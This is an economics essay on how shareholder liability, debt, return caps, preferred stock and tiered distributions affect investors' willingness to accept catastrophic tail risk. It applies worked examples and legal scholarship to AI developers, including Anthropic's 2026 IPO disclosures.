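# How investor return structures change appetite for catastrophic tail risk

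## Who gains and who loses when a company risks a disaster

A shareholder, a lender and a venture capital fund may each put a million dollars into the same company and get back very different sums, because each has agreed to a different payoff. A payoff is the amount an investor receives, depending on what the company turns out to be worth. Under any of these payoffs, the most an investor can lose is the million dollars.

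People outside the company have no such protection. An explosion at a chemical plant or a leak from a virus laboratory can cost them many times what the company owns, and many AI researchers fear the same of advanced AI systems. A small probability of a loss far larger than the company's assets is called a catastrophic tail risk, after the far end, or "tail", of a probability distribution, where rare outcomes lie. Economists and lawyers have worried for decades that investors whose losses are limited accept too much of this risk. It is less clear whether the form of the return matters. Investors whose gains are capped, or who have a first claim on the proceeds, might tolerate more or less of the risk than ordinary shareholders do.

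### What each claim pays

Holders of ordinary shares, or common stock, are called residual claimants because they are entitled to a fraction of whatever remains after the company has paid every claim that ranks ahead of theirs. A fifth of the shares in a debt-free company worth $10bn is worth $2bn.

A lender, by contrast, has a fixed claim and is paid before shareholders. If a company owes $4bn and turns out to be worth $10bn, the lender gets $4bn and the shareholders get $6bn. If it turns out to be worth $3bn, the lender gets all $3bn and the shareholders get nothing.

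Limited liability is the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, stockholders "shall not be personally liable for the payment of the corporation's debts", unless their own conduct makes them liable or the company's charter provides otherwise. Those debts include damages. If a company with $1bn of assets owes injured people $50bn, its shareholders end with zero rather than minus $49bn, and the injured people go without the remaining $49bn.

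Limited liability has a serious defence. If every shareholder were liable for all of a company's debts, a person with a few hundred dollars of stock could owe billions, and would need to monitor the other shareholders' wealth. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, accepts both points but still wants to abolish the rule where the creditor is an accident victim. A bank can refuse to lend to a reckless company or charge it more interest, but a family living downwind has no such negotiation with the company.

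Start-up investors usually hold preferred stock instead of ordinary shares. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss (2026), explains that this stock carries a liquidation preference, a fixed amount paid to its holders before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and a right to convert into ordinary shares when that would pay better. An investor who paid $2bn for a fifth of a company therefore receives $2bn if the company sells for $3bn, instead of the $0.6bn that ordinary shares would have paid. If it sells for $20bn, the investor converts and receives $4bn. The liquidation preference is one kind of preferred return, an amount that one class of investor must receive before the next class receives anything. In another kind, common in private investment funds, investors get back their money plus a set annual percentage before the fund's managers share in the profit.

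A return cap limits how much an investor can receive and sends the excess to someone else. If the cap is $3bn, an investor whose fifth of a $20bn company is worth $4bn receives $3bn, and the remaining $1bn goes to, for example, a charity. OpenAI once had this type of cap, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent.

Under a tiered distribution, each party's share changes as total proceeds pass set thresholds. Suppose investors take the first $2bn, 80% of the next $5bn and half of everything beyond that, and the managers take the rest. If proceeds are $10bn, the managers get $2.5bn. If proceeds double to $20bn, the managers get $7.5bn, three times as much.

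Each row below describes a separate company in which no other claim ranks ahead of the one shown.

| Claim | Company worth $0 | Worth $3bn | Worth $10bn | Worth $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the ordinary shares | $0 | $0.6bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| A loan of $4bn | $0 | $3bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Preferred stock: first $2bn, or one fifth | $0 | $2bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| One fifth of the shares, with a $3bn cap | $0 | $0.6bn | $2bn | $3bn |
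| Managers' part of the tiered distribution | $0 | $0.2bn | $2.5bn | $7.5bn |

The rows differ a good deal towards the right, but they are identical in the column for a worthless company, and would be whether the company had run out of customers or poisoned a city.

### Three meanings of "risk"

Much confusion in this subject arises because people use "risk" to mean three different things. An investor who calls a company risky often means that its value could vary widely, so that in a few years it may be worth $5bn or $15bn. Risk can also mean the chance that the company is destroyed and its investors lose everything, or the harm it could do to people who hold no claim on it.

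The risk to a company's investors can be completely unrelated to the risk it poses to outsiders. A biotechnology start-up with a single drug in trials has enormous swings in value and a high chance of failure, yet if the drug simply does not work, hardly anyone but its backers is worse off. A company can also harm outsiders without reducing its investors' returns. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point to products and manufacturing processes whose dangers come to light only after many years. Owners can wind the company up before then and share out its assets. American state law commonly lets claimants pursue those owners for three to five years after the dissolution, so people whose illness takes twenty years to appear are left to bear the full harm.

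A return structure directly affects the investor's appetite for the first two kinds of risk, because every payoff in the table depends only on the company's value. Changing the cap or the preference changes the investor's interest in swings in that value or in the company's survival. Harm to outsiders affects the investor only when it lowers the company's value through lawsuits, fines or departing customers, and once the company is worth nothing, further harm costs the investor nothing more.

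Owners can also weaken that feedback on purpose. Hansmann and Kraakman note that accident victims rank behind secured lenders in an American bankruptcy, so when a company borrows more of a given amount of capital, its victims can expect to collect less. LoPucki describes large businesses that place dangerous operations in thinly funded subsidiaries, take out the profits as dividends and abandon the subsidiary if an accident happens. No general law stops them by requiring companies to hold minimum capital or buy liability insurance. He cites an estimate that American business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto third parties in 2017, about a fifth of national output. That figure covers far more than disasters, and LoPucki is arguing a case, but it suggests that the feedback is weak even for losses well short of catastrophe.

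The indirect route has another weakness. A contract that makes investors dislike swings in value protects outsiders only if the plan with the wider swings is also the more dangerous one, which is often true but not guaranteed.

### A careful plan and a fast plan

Suppose a company must choose between two plans. The careful plan makes the company worth $10bn for certain. The fast plan has a 99% chance of making it worth $10.5bn and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does $500bn of harm to outsiders. The company has no debt or insurance, its owners all hold ordinary shares, and none of them is among the victims.

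Weighting each outcome of the fast plan by its probability gives:

- Owners: 0.99 × $10.5bn + 0.01 × $0 = $10.395bn
- Outsiders: 0.01 × −$500bn = −$5bn
- Society as a whole: $10.395bn − $5bn = $5.395bn

The careful plan is worth $10bn to the owners and $10bn to society as a whole. The fast plan is worth about $10.4bn to the owners but only about $5.4bn to society. By choosing the fast plan, the owners gain $395 million on average and impose an average loss of $5bn on other people, which is nearly $13 of harm for each dollar gained.

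The owners' sum does not include the $500bn, so it would come out the same if that figure were $5 trillion. The probability of disaster does matter to them, because they would lose their company in one, and they would reject the fast plan if that probability rose above about 4.8%. For society, the fast plan stops being worthwhile at about 0.1%. Between those two probabilities, owners who follow their own interest will choose a plan that leaves the world poorer on average than the alternative.

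Hansmann and Kraakman made the stronger claim that a hazardous company can be an attractive investment even when its net value to society is negative. The example supports this if the chance of disaster is changed to 3%. The fast plan is then still worth $10.2bn to the owners, slightly more than the careful plan, but its value to society is minus $4.8bn.

The company can't be made to pay for all the harm, because it doesn't have $500bn. If the owners had to pay that sum themselves, the fast plan would be worth $5.4bn to them too, and they would choose the careful one. But even if all of the company's $10bn survived the disaster and went to the victims, they would recover only two cents on the dollar. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate its victims fully and, as a result, taking too little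 care.

For simplicity, the sums treat owners as indifferent between a sure $10bn and a gamble with the same average. Hansmann and Kraakman think that is reasonable for a parent company with many subsidiaries, and they note that shareholders in public companies can spread their money so that one failure does them little harm. It is much less reasonable for a founder whose whole fortune is in the firm. The social total also leaves out any benefit to customers that the owners do not capture in profit. If the fast plan delivered a useful product sooner, and the extra benefit to customers averaged more than about $4.6bn, the fast plan would be better for society too. People who favour rapid AI development generally believe that the benefits of speed are large, so part of the dispute is about the size of this omitted benefit.

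### Why the question is pressing for AI

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. American law requires a prospectus to describe the risks to investors. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems developed without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused or weaponized them, or if the systems replicated or operated with a high degree of autonomy. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history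 to go to such existential extremes.

The length of a risk section is poor evidence of how likely the risks are, because lawyers write it partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the whole filing, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has been blunter elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His guess covers the whole technology rather than any one company's plans, but it is far above the 1% in the example.

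The prospectus also shows how the third kind of risk can turn into the first. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and loss of reputation and so "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the document covers how AI could harm shareholders but omits how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second statement for the public. His description of the filing is fair, but his criticism is a little harsh on its drafters, because a prospectus is meant to inform people buying the shares.

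Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Even a market value that large does not mean the company could pay the $500bn in the example. The value rests on expected future profits, and a disaster grave enough to produce such a claim would probably wipe out most of them. Cash is a better guide to what victims could collect, and Mowshowitz put Anthropic's at $131bn before the offering. That would cover damages of $20bn, the sum at which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tests whether AI developers are judgment-proof, but not $500bn. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to make up such a difference.

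Investors' appetite for risk affects what Anthropic does only to the extent that investors steer the company, and its unusual set of share classes limits their control. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose.

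No AI company has yet caused a disaster as large as the one in the example, so evidence on return structures must come from elsewhere. Theorists can work out which plan each payoff rewards, and laboratory experiments can test whether people take the reward when someone else bears the loss. Past changes in liability law show what real owners did when their exposure changed. Pay and fund contracts show how options, hurdles and caps correlate with risk-taking in ordinary business. The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic show which limits AI investors will accept and for how long.

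## Theory: how limited liability rewards risk

A call option pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds a fixed level, and otherwise pays nothing. An option to buy a share for $20 is worth $5 on its last day if the share trades at $25, and nothing if it trades at $15. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, pointed out that shareholders in an indebted company hold such an option on the company. In effect the lenders own the company, and the shareholders can buy it back by repaying the debt. If the company turns out to be worth less than the debt, the shareholders leave it to the lenders.

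### Shares as options

Let V be the company's value on the day its debt falls due, and D the amount it owes. The shareholders then receive

max(V − D, 0)

which means V − D or zero, whichever is greater. The lenders receive the rest, which is never more than D.

The table below applies this to a company that owes $4bn. Where a row gives two values, they are equally likely, and the company is worth $10bn on average in every row.

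| Value of the company | Shareholders' average | Lenders' average |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn for certain | $6bn | $4bn |
| $5bn or $15bn | $6bn | $4bn |
| $2bn or $18bn | $7bn | $3bn |
| $0 or $20bn | $8bn | $2bn |

In the second row, the company can repay its debt either way, so the wider swing doesn't change the shareholders' average. In the last two rows, it may be unable to repay, and every dollar the shareholders gain comes from the lenders. Economists call the shareholders' payoff convex because wider swings in the company's value can raise its average, and the lenders' payoff concave because wider swings can lower its average.

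Real companies have a whole range of possible values instead of two. Black and Scholes assumed that the value moves randomly, with a constant volatility σ (the standard deviation of its annual returns), and derived today's value of the shares:

V·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V is now the company's value today, T is the number of years until the debt falls due, r is the interest rate, and N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Suppose a company worth $10bn today owes $4bn in ten years, and the interest rate is 4%. At a volatility of 20%, the shares are worth $7.34bn and the debt $2.66bn. At 60%, the shares are worth $8.43bn and the debt $1.57bn. The higher volatility shifts about $1.1bn from lenders to shareholders without changing the company's total value.

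*On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton, 1973) extended this approach to the interest that risky borrowers pay. Economists credit Merton with the general result that shares in an indebted company gain value as the spread of possible outcomes widens.

### Risk shifting and the lender's replies

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, used this result to explain why nobody lends $100m to a business in which the owner has invested $10,000. Such an owner would look for investments with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compared him to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of his own. Choosing a riskier plan because others bear part of the loss is called risk shifting.

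Owners may even prefer a plan that makes the company less valuable. Suppose the company that owes $4bn can either be worth $10bn for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of being worth $18bn or nothing. The gamble is worth only $9bn on average, but it raises the shareholders' average from $6bn to $7bn because it cuts the lenders' average from $4bn to $2bn. As Jensen and Meckling showed, shareholders gain from the worse plan whenever the lenders lose more than the company as a whole does.

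Lenders can anticipate this gamble, and if they do, they will lend only $2bn (ignoring interest) in return for a promise to repay $4bn. The owner then has $2bn in cash and shares worth $7bn, a total of $9bn. If the lenders could trust him to choose the safe plan, he would have $4bn in cash and shares worth $6bn, a total of $10bn. The owner bears the whole $1bn loss, so he has a reason to bind himself to the safe plan.

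A borrower can protect lenders by agreeing to covenants, which are conditions in a loan contract that commonly restrict dividends and further borrowing. Black and Scholes explained the restriction on dividends with an extreme case, in which a company sells everything it owns, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and leaves the lenders with an empty shell. Covenants are less effective at controlling the risk of everyday decisions. Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would require conditions so detailed that the lenders would practically have to manage the company themselves.

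Lenders can also charge more interest, but this makes gambling more tempting. Lenders who expect a borrower to gamble would require $8bn in repayment for a $4bn loan, since they would be repaid only half the time. With $8bn owed, the safe plan leaves the shareholders $2bn and the gamble leaves them $5bn on average, so the gamble's advantage grows from $1bn to $3bn. Hiemann (2020) therefore analyses interest rates and covenants together in *Covenants, Interest Rates, and the Cost of Debt*.

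Lenders' efforts to protect themselves do little for people outside the company. The fast plan raises a company's value from $10bn to $10.5bn but has a 1% chance of destroying it and doing $500bn of harm. If the company owes $4bn, the possible disaster costs its lenders $40m on average. If the lenders don't notice the plan, the owners gain $435m on average, compared with $395m if there were no debt. If the lenders do notice, they will demand about $40m more in repayment, and the owners' gain falls back to $395m. The owners choose the fast plan in both cases. Even perfectly vigilant lenders only push a company towards the plan that is best for its investors as a group, without counting the $5bn of average harm to outsiders.

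### The judgment-proof model

An accident victim is like a lender who never agreed to lend. If a debt-free company with assets W owes damages H, its shareholders keep max(W − H, 0), which is the earlier formula with damages in place of debt.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care such a company will take. In his model, x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less and less. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the average harm:

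x + p(x)·H

Under strict liability, a company owes damages for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. But it can't pay more than it has, so a company that cares only about its own costs minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, W)

In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cause $100,000 of harm the same as one that would cause $30,000.

In the example, cutting the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% is worth $2.5bn to outsiders (0.5% of $500bn) but only $50m to the owners of a $10bn company (0.5% of $10bn). The owners would reject a safety measure that cost $100m, although it would save other people 25 times that much on average.

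The gap widens as the company becomes safer. Suppose that each halving of the risk costs $35m. The first halving saves the owners $50m, so they pay for it. The second would save them only $25m, so they stop with the risk at 0.5%. For society, each of the first seven halvings is worth its cost. Together they would cost $245m and reduce the risk to about 1 in 12,800, which is 64 times lower than the level the owners choose.

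Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes the required care escapes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If the law required all seven halvings, owners would pay for them once the company had about $224bn to lose, compared with about $448bn under strict liability. A $10bn company would not make all seven under either rule. Under negligence, its owners could pay $245m to comply, or pay $35m for one halving and accept a 0.5% chance of losing $10bn, for an average total cost of $85m.

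Limited liability also affects whether a company undertakes a dangerous activity at all. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, simply because it cannot lose more than the $100m. Regulators can order safety equipment, but that does not make the utility pay for the harm it may still cause, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without.

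Hansmann and Kraakman add that limited liability can make companies too small as well as too large. A taxi firm that buys another cab exposes more property to claims from everyone its cabs injure, so its owners may keep it inefficiently small. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the opposite where there is a low risk of an accident, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, with damages far greater than the company's value. Expanding gives the owners little more to lose, so the company may grow too large.

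### Why ruin alone has no appeal

Shareholders have no reason to accept a risk of ruin that brings no chance of a larger gain. A plan that had a 1% chance of destroying a $10bn company and no other effect would reduce the average value of its shares to $9.9bn, so the shareholders would reject it. Wider swings helped the shareholders in the table above because every fall in the lower value came with an equal rise in the higher one.

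There must therefore be some gain in the ordinary case, when nothing goes wrong. If p is the probability of disaster and W is what the owners would lose, the gain must be larger than

p·W / (1 − p)

For a 1% risk to a $10bn company, this comes to about $101m. For society to benefit as well, the gain would have to be about $5.15bn. The fast plan's $500m gain is above the first figure but far below the second.

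The gain might come from launching a product a few months earlier or from skipping an expensive test. The theory therefore predicts carelessness only where care costs money, and is compatible with firms adopting safety measures that pay for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses this distinction to separate two kinds of AI safety work. Competition encourages developers to reduce factual errors, because they can expect more accurate models to win customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no reliable commercial advantage. The two kinds of work can overlap in practice, since a technique developed for everyday reliability may also make catastrophes less likely.

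### What holds owners back

The model counts only a company's current assets, but owners who lose the company also lose its future profits. The economist Michael Keeley applied this idea to American banks in 1990. He argued that they took more risk as competition eroded the value of their charters, the licences that had let them earn unusually high profits.

The $10bn in the example is the value of the whole company, including its future profits. If a court could seize only $2bn of it, the victims would collect at most $2bn. The owners would still lose $10bn, so they would take as much care as a $10bn loss justifies.

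Higher expected profits make owners more cautious only if the reward for taking the risk does not grow in proportion. If the fast plan added $500m whatever the company was worth, owners would reject it once the company was worth more than $49.5bn, but if it added 5%, they would accept it at any size. This matters for AI because investors' hopes of vast profits often depend on moving fast, and profits that a company can collect only by taking the risk give its owners no reason to avoid it.

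Fear of bankruptcy can also make a company less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because it owes too much in damages or because its profits are too low. A company more threatened by damages may take more care than is efficient. When low profits are the greater threat, it takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. According to the 2025 article, this second case probably fitted AI start-ups, many of which were making enormous losses and feared falling behind their rivals more than a rare accident.

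This effect could be strong. Suppose the careful plan in the example had a 10% chance of letting a rival overtake the company and leave it worthless. The careful plan would then be worth $9bn on average, and the owners would tolerate a disaster risk of up to 14.3% in the fast plan, compared with 4.8% before.

Founders have more reason for caution than investors who spread their money. Suppose a founder owns a fifth of the shares, has $20m elsewhere and, as economists commonly assume, values each doubling of her wealth equally. She would reject the fast plan if the chance of disaster were above roughly 1%. Her limit is far below the 4.8% that well-diversified investors would accept, but still ten times the 0.1% at which the plan stops being worthwhile for society.

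Salaried managers also stand to lose from bankruptcy. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers with skills specific to one company may avoid bankruptcy even when the risk would suit the shareholders. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research finding that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors for quarterly earnings. If a company has a 1% chance of disaster each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before one happens. I don't expect career concerns to make managers careful about risks this rare.

 

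Owners may also expect a government rescue, because governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. If the owners thought there was an even chance of a rescue that preserved the full value of their shares, they would tolerate twice the disaster risk in the fast plan, or about 9.5%. A rescue that paid the victims but let the shareholders lose everything would not change the owners' incentives. Lenders who expected a rescue to protect them would have less reason to charge for risk or insist on covenants.

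The economist Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that a company with few assets might spend too much on safety. Shavell's main model treats care as effort, but a company usually pays for safety with money that its victims could otherwise have claimed. The owners then minimise x + p(x)·(W − x), and an extra dollar of care costs them only 1 − p dollars, because with probability p they would have lost that dollar anyway. If a ruinous accident has a 60% chance, a dollar of care costs the owners 40 cents. If the chance is 1%, it costs them 99 cents, so Beard's result hardly matters for catastrophic tail risks.

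### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman propose removing the limit on shareholders' liability for damages. Shareholders would pay any damages that the company could not, each in proportion to their holding. Lenders and others who chose to deal with the company would still have no claim on the shareholders' personal wealth.

Someone with $10,000 of shares in the $10bn company owns a millionth of it. After the $500bn disaster, they would owe $500,000. The prospect of such bills would lower the share price as soon as investors learned of the fast plan, giving managers a reason to avoid the plan before any accident happened.

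Hansmann and Kraakman argue that companies already organise themselves to take advantage of the present limit on liability. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors transport its crude oil to insulate itself from liability for spills.

The traditional objection to unlimited liability is that it would deter investors and stop them from reducing their risk by spreading their money across many companies. Jensen and Meckling thought this argument incomplete, because limited liability moves the risk to someone else without removing it. They also expected each shareholder's bill to be modest in a company with many owners. That is reasonable for an ordinary bankruptcy, but not for a catastrophe that leaves shareholders owing fifty times their investment. Limited liability, however, leaves that loss with the victims, who are usually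 less able to spread it.

Jensen and Meckling put more weight on the cost of monitoring other shareholders' wealth, which might exceed the extra interest that lenders charge for accepting limited liability. But accident victims receive no such interest, and shareholders would not need to monitor each other's wealth if each were liable only for a proportional share of the firm's debts and never had to cover anyone else's.

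Collecting the money is a more serious difficulty. Legal critics responded in 1992 that courts would struggle to enforce such claims across state and national borders, and that investors would use capital markets to get around the rule. Shares in dangerous companies might pass to investors whom the courts could not reach. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that shareholders can also declare personal bankruptcy or rearrange their property to keep it from claimants. Unlimited liability therefore increases the amount victims can recover, but that amount is still limited.

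Catastrophic tail risks are rare by definition, so a lack of past cases is weak evidence about them. Some defenders of limited liability nonetheless doubt that there is much of a problem to solve, because they see few examples of large companies leaving accident victims unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that the burden of justifying limited liability now falls on its defenders, but conceded that whether it is justified depends on facts that are hard to establish. Past changes in shareholders' liability provide some of those facts.

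Lawmakers could instead require dangerous companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. A requirement of $500bn in assets would exclude almost every company in the world, including one whose project's benefits would far exceed the $5bn of average harm.

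In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, Glynn proposes making top corporate officers liable for the harm their companies do. Shavell (1986) reasoned that extending liability to people other than the company reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the company does. Shareholders in a large public company together have plenty of assets but little control, while its officers have control but could together pay only a tiny part of a $500bn claim.

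## Theory: what caps, preferred returns and tiers change

A return cap turns an investor into something close to a lender. If the cap is K, the excess goes to a charity and the company turns out to be worth V, the investors get

min(V, K)

which means V or K, whichever is smaller. A lender gets the same from a company that owes K. The charity gets

max(V − K, 0)

which is a call option on the company. The two amounts always add up to V, so the cap only divides the company's value and does nothing to the size of the risk.

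Capped investors usually have no repayment date they can enforce through bankruptcy, but they dislike swings in value as much as a lender does. If a company is worth $10bn today and investors may take at most $4bn from it in ten years, their claim has the same Black-Scholes value as a $4bn debt due then. A rise in volatility from 20% to 60% would therefore shift about $1.1bn from them to the charity.

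### A $5bn cap on the example company

Suppose the investors in the example company agree to a cap of $5bn. Under the careful plan the company is worth $10bn, so investors and charity get $5bn each. Under the fast plan, which has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the averages are:

- Investors: 0.99 × $5bn = $4.95bn
- Charity: 0.99 × $5.5bn = $5.445bn

The fast plan now costs the investors $50m on average and brings the charity $445m. Their combined gain is still $395m, the same as uncapped owners would have made, and outsiders still lose $5bn on average. The cap has moved the financial incentive to gamble from the investors to the residual claimant, even though that claimant is a charity.

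The charity also has more appetite for the gamble than ordinary owners would. It gains on average from the fast plan if the chance of disaster is below 9.1%, compared with 4.8% for uncapped owners, because it has less to lose in a disaster and collects the whole $500m reward for success. An $8bn cap would raise the charity's threshold to 20%. With a $10bn cap, it would receive nothing from the careful plan, so it would gain financially from the fast plan if there were any chance of success.

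A charity need not follow its financial interest. If its purpose is to protect the public, its trustees should count the $5bn of average harm and reject the fast plan. But outsiders are then relying on the trustees' sense of duty to outweigh the charity's financial interest in the fast plan.

### How low the cap must be

If investors' returns are capped at K, where K is between $10bn and $10.5bn, they get $10bn from the careful plan and an average of 0.99 × K from the fast one. They prefer the fast plan when K exceeds about $10.1bn ($10bn / 0.99). A cap above $10.5bn has no effect on the choice.

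A cap just above the switching point still weakens the temptation to choose the fast plan. With a cap of $10.2bn, investors gain only $98m from that plan instead of $395m. Weiss thinks this is the logic behind capping profits to protect the public. Investors and employees may be willing to give up a limited amount of money for the sake of others, and a cap keeps the amount they must give up small.

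An investor who owns only part of the company reaches a given cap at a higher company value. Someone with a fifth of the shares and a $3bn cap reaches the cap when the company is worth $15bn. That investor gets $2bn from the careful plan and $2.079bn from the fast one, the same as with no cap.

Investors in young companies will also insist on high caps. If nine out of ten such companies fail and pay nothing, investors need at least ten times their money from the tenth to break even. A start-up is therefore likely to be worth far less than its cap allows at first, and during that time its investors have much the same appetite for risk as uncapped ones. The cap makes them cautious only after the company has succeeded. This might be the right time for AI if the most dangerous systems come from companies that are already very valuable, but the cap does little to restrain a start-up that cuts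 corners to become valuable.

### Paying for safety

Suppose the company could spend $0.4bn on safety to remove the disaster risk from the fast plan. It would then be worth $10.1bn for certain. The table shows average values.

| | Careful plan | Fast plan | Fast plan with the safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped owners | $10bn | $10.395bn | $10.1bn |
| Investors with a $5bn cap | $5bn | $4.95bn | $5bn |
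| Residual claimant behind the cap | $5bn | $5.445bn | $5.1bn |
| Society | $10bn | $5.395bn | $10.1bn |

Uncapped owners who can take the fast plan as it is would reject the measure, because it costs them $295m more than it saves. Capped investors would accept it, because it protects them and the residual claimant pays the full cost. They get $5bn whether or not the company spends the money.

Capped investors are also poor judges of when to stop reducing risk, because someone else pays for it. They would want the measure added to the fast plan even if it cost $5.5bn, although removing the risk is worth only $5.1bn to society. Uncapped owners would pay at most $105m for it. In the earlier example where each halving of the risk costs $35m, capped investors would approve the eighth and ninth halvings, although society should stop after the seventh. For catastrophic tail risks, spending too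 much on safety is probably a better mistake than spending too little, but the residual claimant has strong reason to resist it.

### When a cap turns investors against safety

So far, the safety measure has had a known cost and has prevented ruin. Many real measures are commercial bets that might win customers and avoid lawsuits, or might cost more than they bring in. Weiss argues that a cap can make investors oppose such measures even when they are good for both the company and the public.

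His example is a start-up called Alpha, which its two equal owners expect to sell for $100m. Juliette has no cap, but Romeo must give anything he receives above his cap to a nonprofit. Alpha's managers propose a safety feature that would benefit society, and either owner can veto it. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120m, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90m, because the savings don't cover the cost of development. On average it adds $5m to the price. Juliette would get half of that, so she supports the feature, but whether Romeo does depends on the level of his cap.

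| Romeo's cap | Without the feature | If the price is $90m | If the price is $120m | Average change from the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| $50m | $50m | $45m | $50m | −$2.5m |
| $500m | $50m | $45m | $60m | +$2.5m |

With a $5m cap, Romeo gets the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public would lead him to agree to the feature. With a $500m cap, he thinks like Juliette. The problem arises with a $50m cap, because Romeo would bear his full half of any loss and receive none of the gain. He will then veto the feature unless he cares enough about society to give up $2.5m.

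A cap therefore gives investors a reason to oppose a safety measure when the measure could push the company's value below the level at which the cap applies and much of the measure's commercial benefit would arrive above that level. In Alpha's case, this happens for any cap between $45m and $55m.

That range is narrow, and the result depends on treating the $100m as certain. Suppose that without the feature Alpha is equally likely to sell for $50m or $150m, still $100m on average. The feature then raises Romeo's average payout from $25m to $27.5m if the price is going to be low, and he gets $50m either way if it is going to be high. He gains $1.25m on average from the feature, so he has no reason to veto it. He would also support it in the original example if leaving it out carried more than a 5% chance of making Alpha worthless. The defect Weiss found in caps is real, but it is most serious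 for a company whose value is predictable and close to the cap, and whose safety spending does little to prevent ruin.

His other objection, which may matter more in practice, is that a cap limits only the return on the investment itself, and some investors have other ways to profit. A technology company that backs an AI start-up may want early access to its models or may sell it computing power. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to data Weiss cites. He also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

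A small outside profit is enough to cancel a cap's effect. In the example, an investor with a $5bn cap loses $50m on average from the fast plan. If success also brought that investor $51m in sales profits, the fast plan would again be the better choice.

### Preferred returns

Preferred stock combines a capped claim with ordinary shares. If L is the liquidation preference and s is the fraction of the company the investor would own after converting, the payoff is

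max(min(V, L), s·V)

If an investor has a $2bn preference and a right to convert into a fifth of the shares, the payoff rises with the company's value up to $2bn, then stays flat until the company is worth $10bn. In that flat range, the investor gains nothing from growth and wants only to keep the company's value above $2bn. Above $10bn, the investor converts to ordinary shares and gains from growth again.

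The preference can therefore produce caution or have no effect, depending on whether the company is worth enough for the investor to convert. This investor would get the same from each plan as an ordinary shareholder would, and so would choose the fast one. But an investor who had paid $4bn for a quarter of the company would convert only if it were worth more than $16bn. That investor would get $4bn from the careful plan and $3.96bn from the fast one, and so would choose the careful plan.

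Fried and Ganor (2006) worked out what happens when the cautious holders run the company in *Agency Costs of Venture Capitalist Control in Startups*. In their example, venture capitalists have bought 50 preferred shares at $1 each, which entitle them to the first $100 of any proceeds. Founders and employees hold 50 ordinary shares. The company can accept a sale for $110 or stay independent, in which case it is equally likely to end up worth $300 or nothing.

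| | Preferred holders | Ordinary shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for $110 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Stay independent (average) | $75 | $75 | $150 |

Preferred holders who control the board will sell, gaining $25 for themselves and costing the ordinary shareholders $65. Ordinary shareholders who control the board can make the opposite mistake. If success would make the company worth only $200, staying independent is worth $100 on average, which is less than the sale would bring. The ordinary shareholders would still prefer to stay independent, because they would get $50 on average instead of $10 from the sale.

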